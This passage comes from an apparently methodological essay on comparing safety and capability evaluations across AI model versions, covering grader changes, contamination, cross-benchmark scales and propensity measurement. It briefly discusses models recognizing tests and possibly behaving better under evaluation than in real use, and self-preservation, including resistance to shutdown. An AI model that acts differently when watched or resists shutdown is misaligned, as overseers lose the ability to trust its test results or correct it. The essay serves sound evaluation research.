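| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The Anthropic comparison runs from a small model, Haiku, to a large one, Opus, so size may explain part of the increase. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluation awareness grows with size across 15 open models. The Google figures compare two Pro models, so they are better evidence of a change between versions.

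Measuring a model's ability to spot tests raises its own invariance problem. Questions that drew out this ability in one model worked poorly for others, lowering the measured value by up to 0.08, which is more than the whole rise for OpenAI's models. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model.

Their results show what models can recognize when asked, but not whether recognition changes their behavior. Models rarely mention being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least 93.9 percent of the outputs from each of six open models showed no sign of awareness on an honesty test. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so the share of outputs that do show awareness is a lower limit on how often models recognize tests. Kaplan found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, which is mildly reassuring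 for the two small models in that study. The concern is more serious for the largest models, which are better at recognizing tests.

### Splitting a fall in misbehavior

An invented example shows how an evaluator could separate changed behavior from a changed test. A company reports that its old version misbehaved in 20 percent of a set of public scenarios and its new version in only 8 percent. The company also replaced its AI grader between the two tests, and the scenarios went online after the old version was trained but before the new one was.

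An evaluator gives the old version's saved replies to the new grader, which finds misbehavior in 17 percent of them. The evaluator then runs both versions on private scenarios of the same kind.

| Comparison | Old version | New version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scenarios, different graders | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Public scenarios, new grader for both | 17% | 8% | 9 points |
| Private scenarios, new grader for both | 17% | 12% | 5 points |

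The change of grader accounts for 3 points of the original fall. Another 4 points appear only on the public scenarios, probably because the new version was trained on them. The remaining 5 points reflect a change in behavior, at least on tests. If the new version is better at recognizing tests, its behavior in real use may have improved by less than that.

Comparing the fall on public scenarios with the fall on private ones takes far more data than detecting the overall fall. If all the answers are independent, about 130 scenarios give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-point fall, but detecting the 4-point difference between the public and private falls takes about 2,300 scenarios of each kind. Because both versions answer the same scenarios, the number needed would probably be somewhat lower in each case.

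### Which models and settings

A trend across models depends on which models researchers include, just as a trend in students' scores depends on which colleges they sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), scores on two safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. With only seven models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.94 to +0.22, so it was not strong evidence of a trade-off between the tests.

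Several releases from one developer add less evidence than the same number from different developers, because they share data, methods and goals. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for patterns that remained in the scores after accounting for general ability. The main pattern, which was only borderline significant, combined strength at tasks that require acting on a computer with weakness at vision and math. The five models that fit it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Like student samples from the same year, these versions shouldn't count as independent cases.

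Prompts, tools and answer formats are also part of the sample. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites earlier work in which most models did worse on safety tasks that required a classification than on those that required free text. If later evaluations include more free-text tasks, the average safety score can rise even if no model's behavior has changed.

### Putting different tests on one scale

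Evaluators often have to replace a test because new models get nearly everything right. They can still compare old and new models if some models took both tests.

Suppose model A scored 50 percent on an old test and model C scored 73 percent on a new one. Model B took both, scoring 88 percent on the old test and 27 percent on the new one. In log-odds, B's scores are 2 and −1, so the new test is 3 units harder. C's log-odds score of 1 on the new test corresponds to 4 on the old test, or 98 percent. A's log-odds score on the old test is 0, so C is 4 units more capable than A.

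This calculation depends heavily on B. If B's training data included the old test, and B would otherwise have scored 73 percent on it, then the new test is only 2 units harder, C is only 3 units ahead of A, and the calculation exaggerated the progress from A to C by a third.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to many models and tests at once. Epoch AI fits this formula to all the scores:

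expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The slope, like the loading of a questionnaire item, determines how sharply the test separates stronger from weaker models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test, but enough models had scores on several tests to connect the tests to one another.

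Expected scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and shrink the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike the identification problem with age, period and cohort effects, this one is harmless, because the choice of values affects only the zero point and the units and can't reverse a trend.

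With so many links, one leaked test matters less than in the example. New tests with few scores can still distort the scale. To limit this, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar scale, first fits ten tests that connect older and newer models. Neither precaution helps if developers train newer models for all the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can overestimate models that developers have optimized for benchmarks.

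### Why dispositions are harder to link

A single scale measures models' ability fairly well because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual tests and its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though the correlation is high partly because the index includes those tests.

More of an ability helps on every test of it, but a disposition can be too strong as well as too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore treats dispositions, or "propensities", as a separate kind of quantity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides test items for 28 of them, on a scale from −3 to +3. A model gives the desired response to an item if its propensity lies within a certain range. If the range for caution is −1 to +1, a reckless model at −2 and a timid one at +2 both fail. The ECI formula would give both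 models the same score despite their opposite faults.

Tests of dispositions also agree less with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 ability and safety tests. Safety tests with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Whether two tests used an AI grader was a better predictor of their similarity than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

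Some safety tests partly measure ability. In one common bias test, a model reads about a man and a woman who both go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, so a newer model's better score doesn't necessarily mean it is less biased.

The best evidence for a single scale of dispositions is *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models on 37 kinds of behavior, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of oversight. One general factor accounted for 60 percent of the variation. It correlated with the ECI at 0.72 across the 19 models with data on both, so better-behaved models also tended to be more capable.

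The shared method may explain part of this factor, because one AI model graded all the scenarios on the same five-point scale. The grader's scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of 50 conversations, so they probably reflect real behavior too. Petrova and Burden suggest another explanation: developers train their models for all these goals at once. If so, the behaviors could stop varying together as soon as a developer changed its priorities.

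The link with ability is also uncertain. With 19 models, the confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.4 to 0.9, even before accounting for models that share a developer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between general capability and the tendency to take unsafe actions. A general score can also miss a change in one important behavior. Self-preservation was almost unrelated to Petrova and Burden's general factor (−0.11), so a version could become more likely to resist shutdown while its overall score improved.

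### Where the human analogy misleads

Researchers can test only some of the people in a human cohort, but a model version is a single system that they can question thousands of times. To find out whether one version lies more than another, they need a good sample of situations, but not a sample of versions. They do need a sample of versions to make a claim about AI models in general, and the small number of developers limits that evidence.

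The effect size d doesn't carry over well either, because a single version has no spread among individuals. Its only spread is among repeated answers, which may hardly vary at low temperature. Dividing by such a small spread would make a trivial change look very large, so percentage points are a better measure.

The causes of change also differ. Social change affects a generation in many ways at once, and researchers cannot raise a second generation without smartphones for comparison. A developer chooses how to train each version and can train two copies that differ in one respect, as Kaplan did with harmful medical advice. Such experiments can identify causes that researchers could not infer from trends in scores. Developers can also change course, so there is less reason to expect a trend to continue in the next version.

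These are good reasons not to borrow theories about generations or assume that models have human personality traits. The case for the statistical checks still holds, because a changed sample or test can also shift a model's average.

### A design for comparing versions

The most useful step is to run the old and new versions side by side, with the same questions, settings, server and grader. A grader with downloaded weights is safer than a hosted one, which the company might update. Evaluators should give the old version any new test before its developer retires it. When they replace a test, they should give both tests to several versions from different developers, so that the link between the two tests' scores doesn't depend on one model.

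Evaluators should ask each version every question at least twice, as in Kaplan's null test. If they find no change between versions, they should state how large a change they could have missed. They need to test models with adjustable reasoning with reasoning both on and off, since Kaplan's altered model looked unchanged when reasoning was on.

Some questions should stay private, but this gives limited protection with hosted models because an evaluator who sends a question to the model also sends it to the company. Replacing some of the private questions each round reduces the risk, and keeping the rest allows comparison between rounds. Asking questions in opposite forms can reveal a tendency to agree. If the answer format causes problems, the model can give its decision in its own words, and another model can classify it. When Huang tried this, two families of AI graders agreed on 99.3 percent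 of the decisions that both had classified.

Finally, evaluators should publish the result for every question, including refusals and unreadable answers, along with the exact model version and test date. They can identify private questions by number without revealing the text. Readers could then check whether misread answers caused the sharp fall in Qwen's scores.
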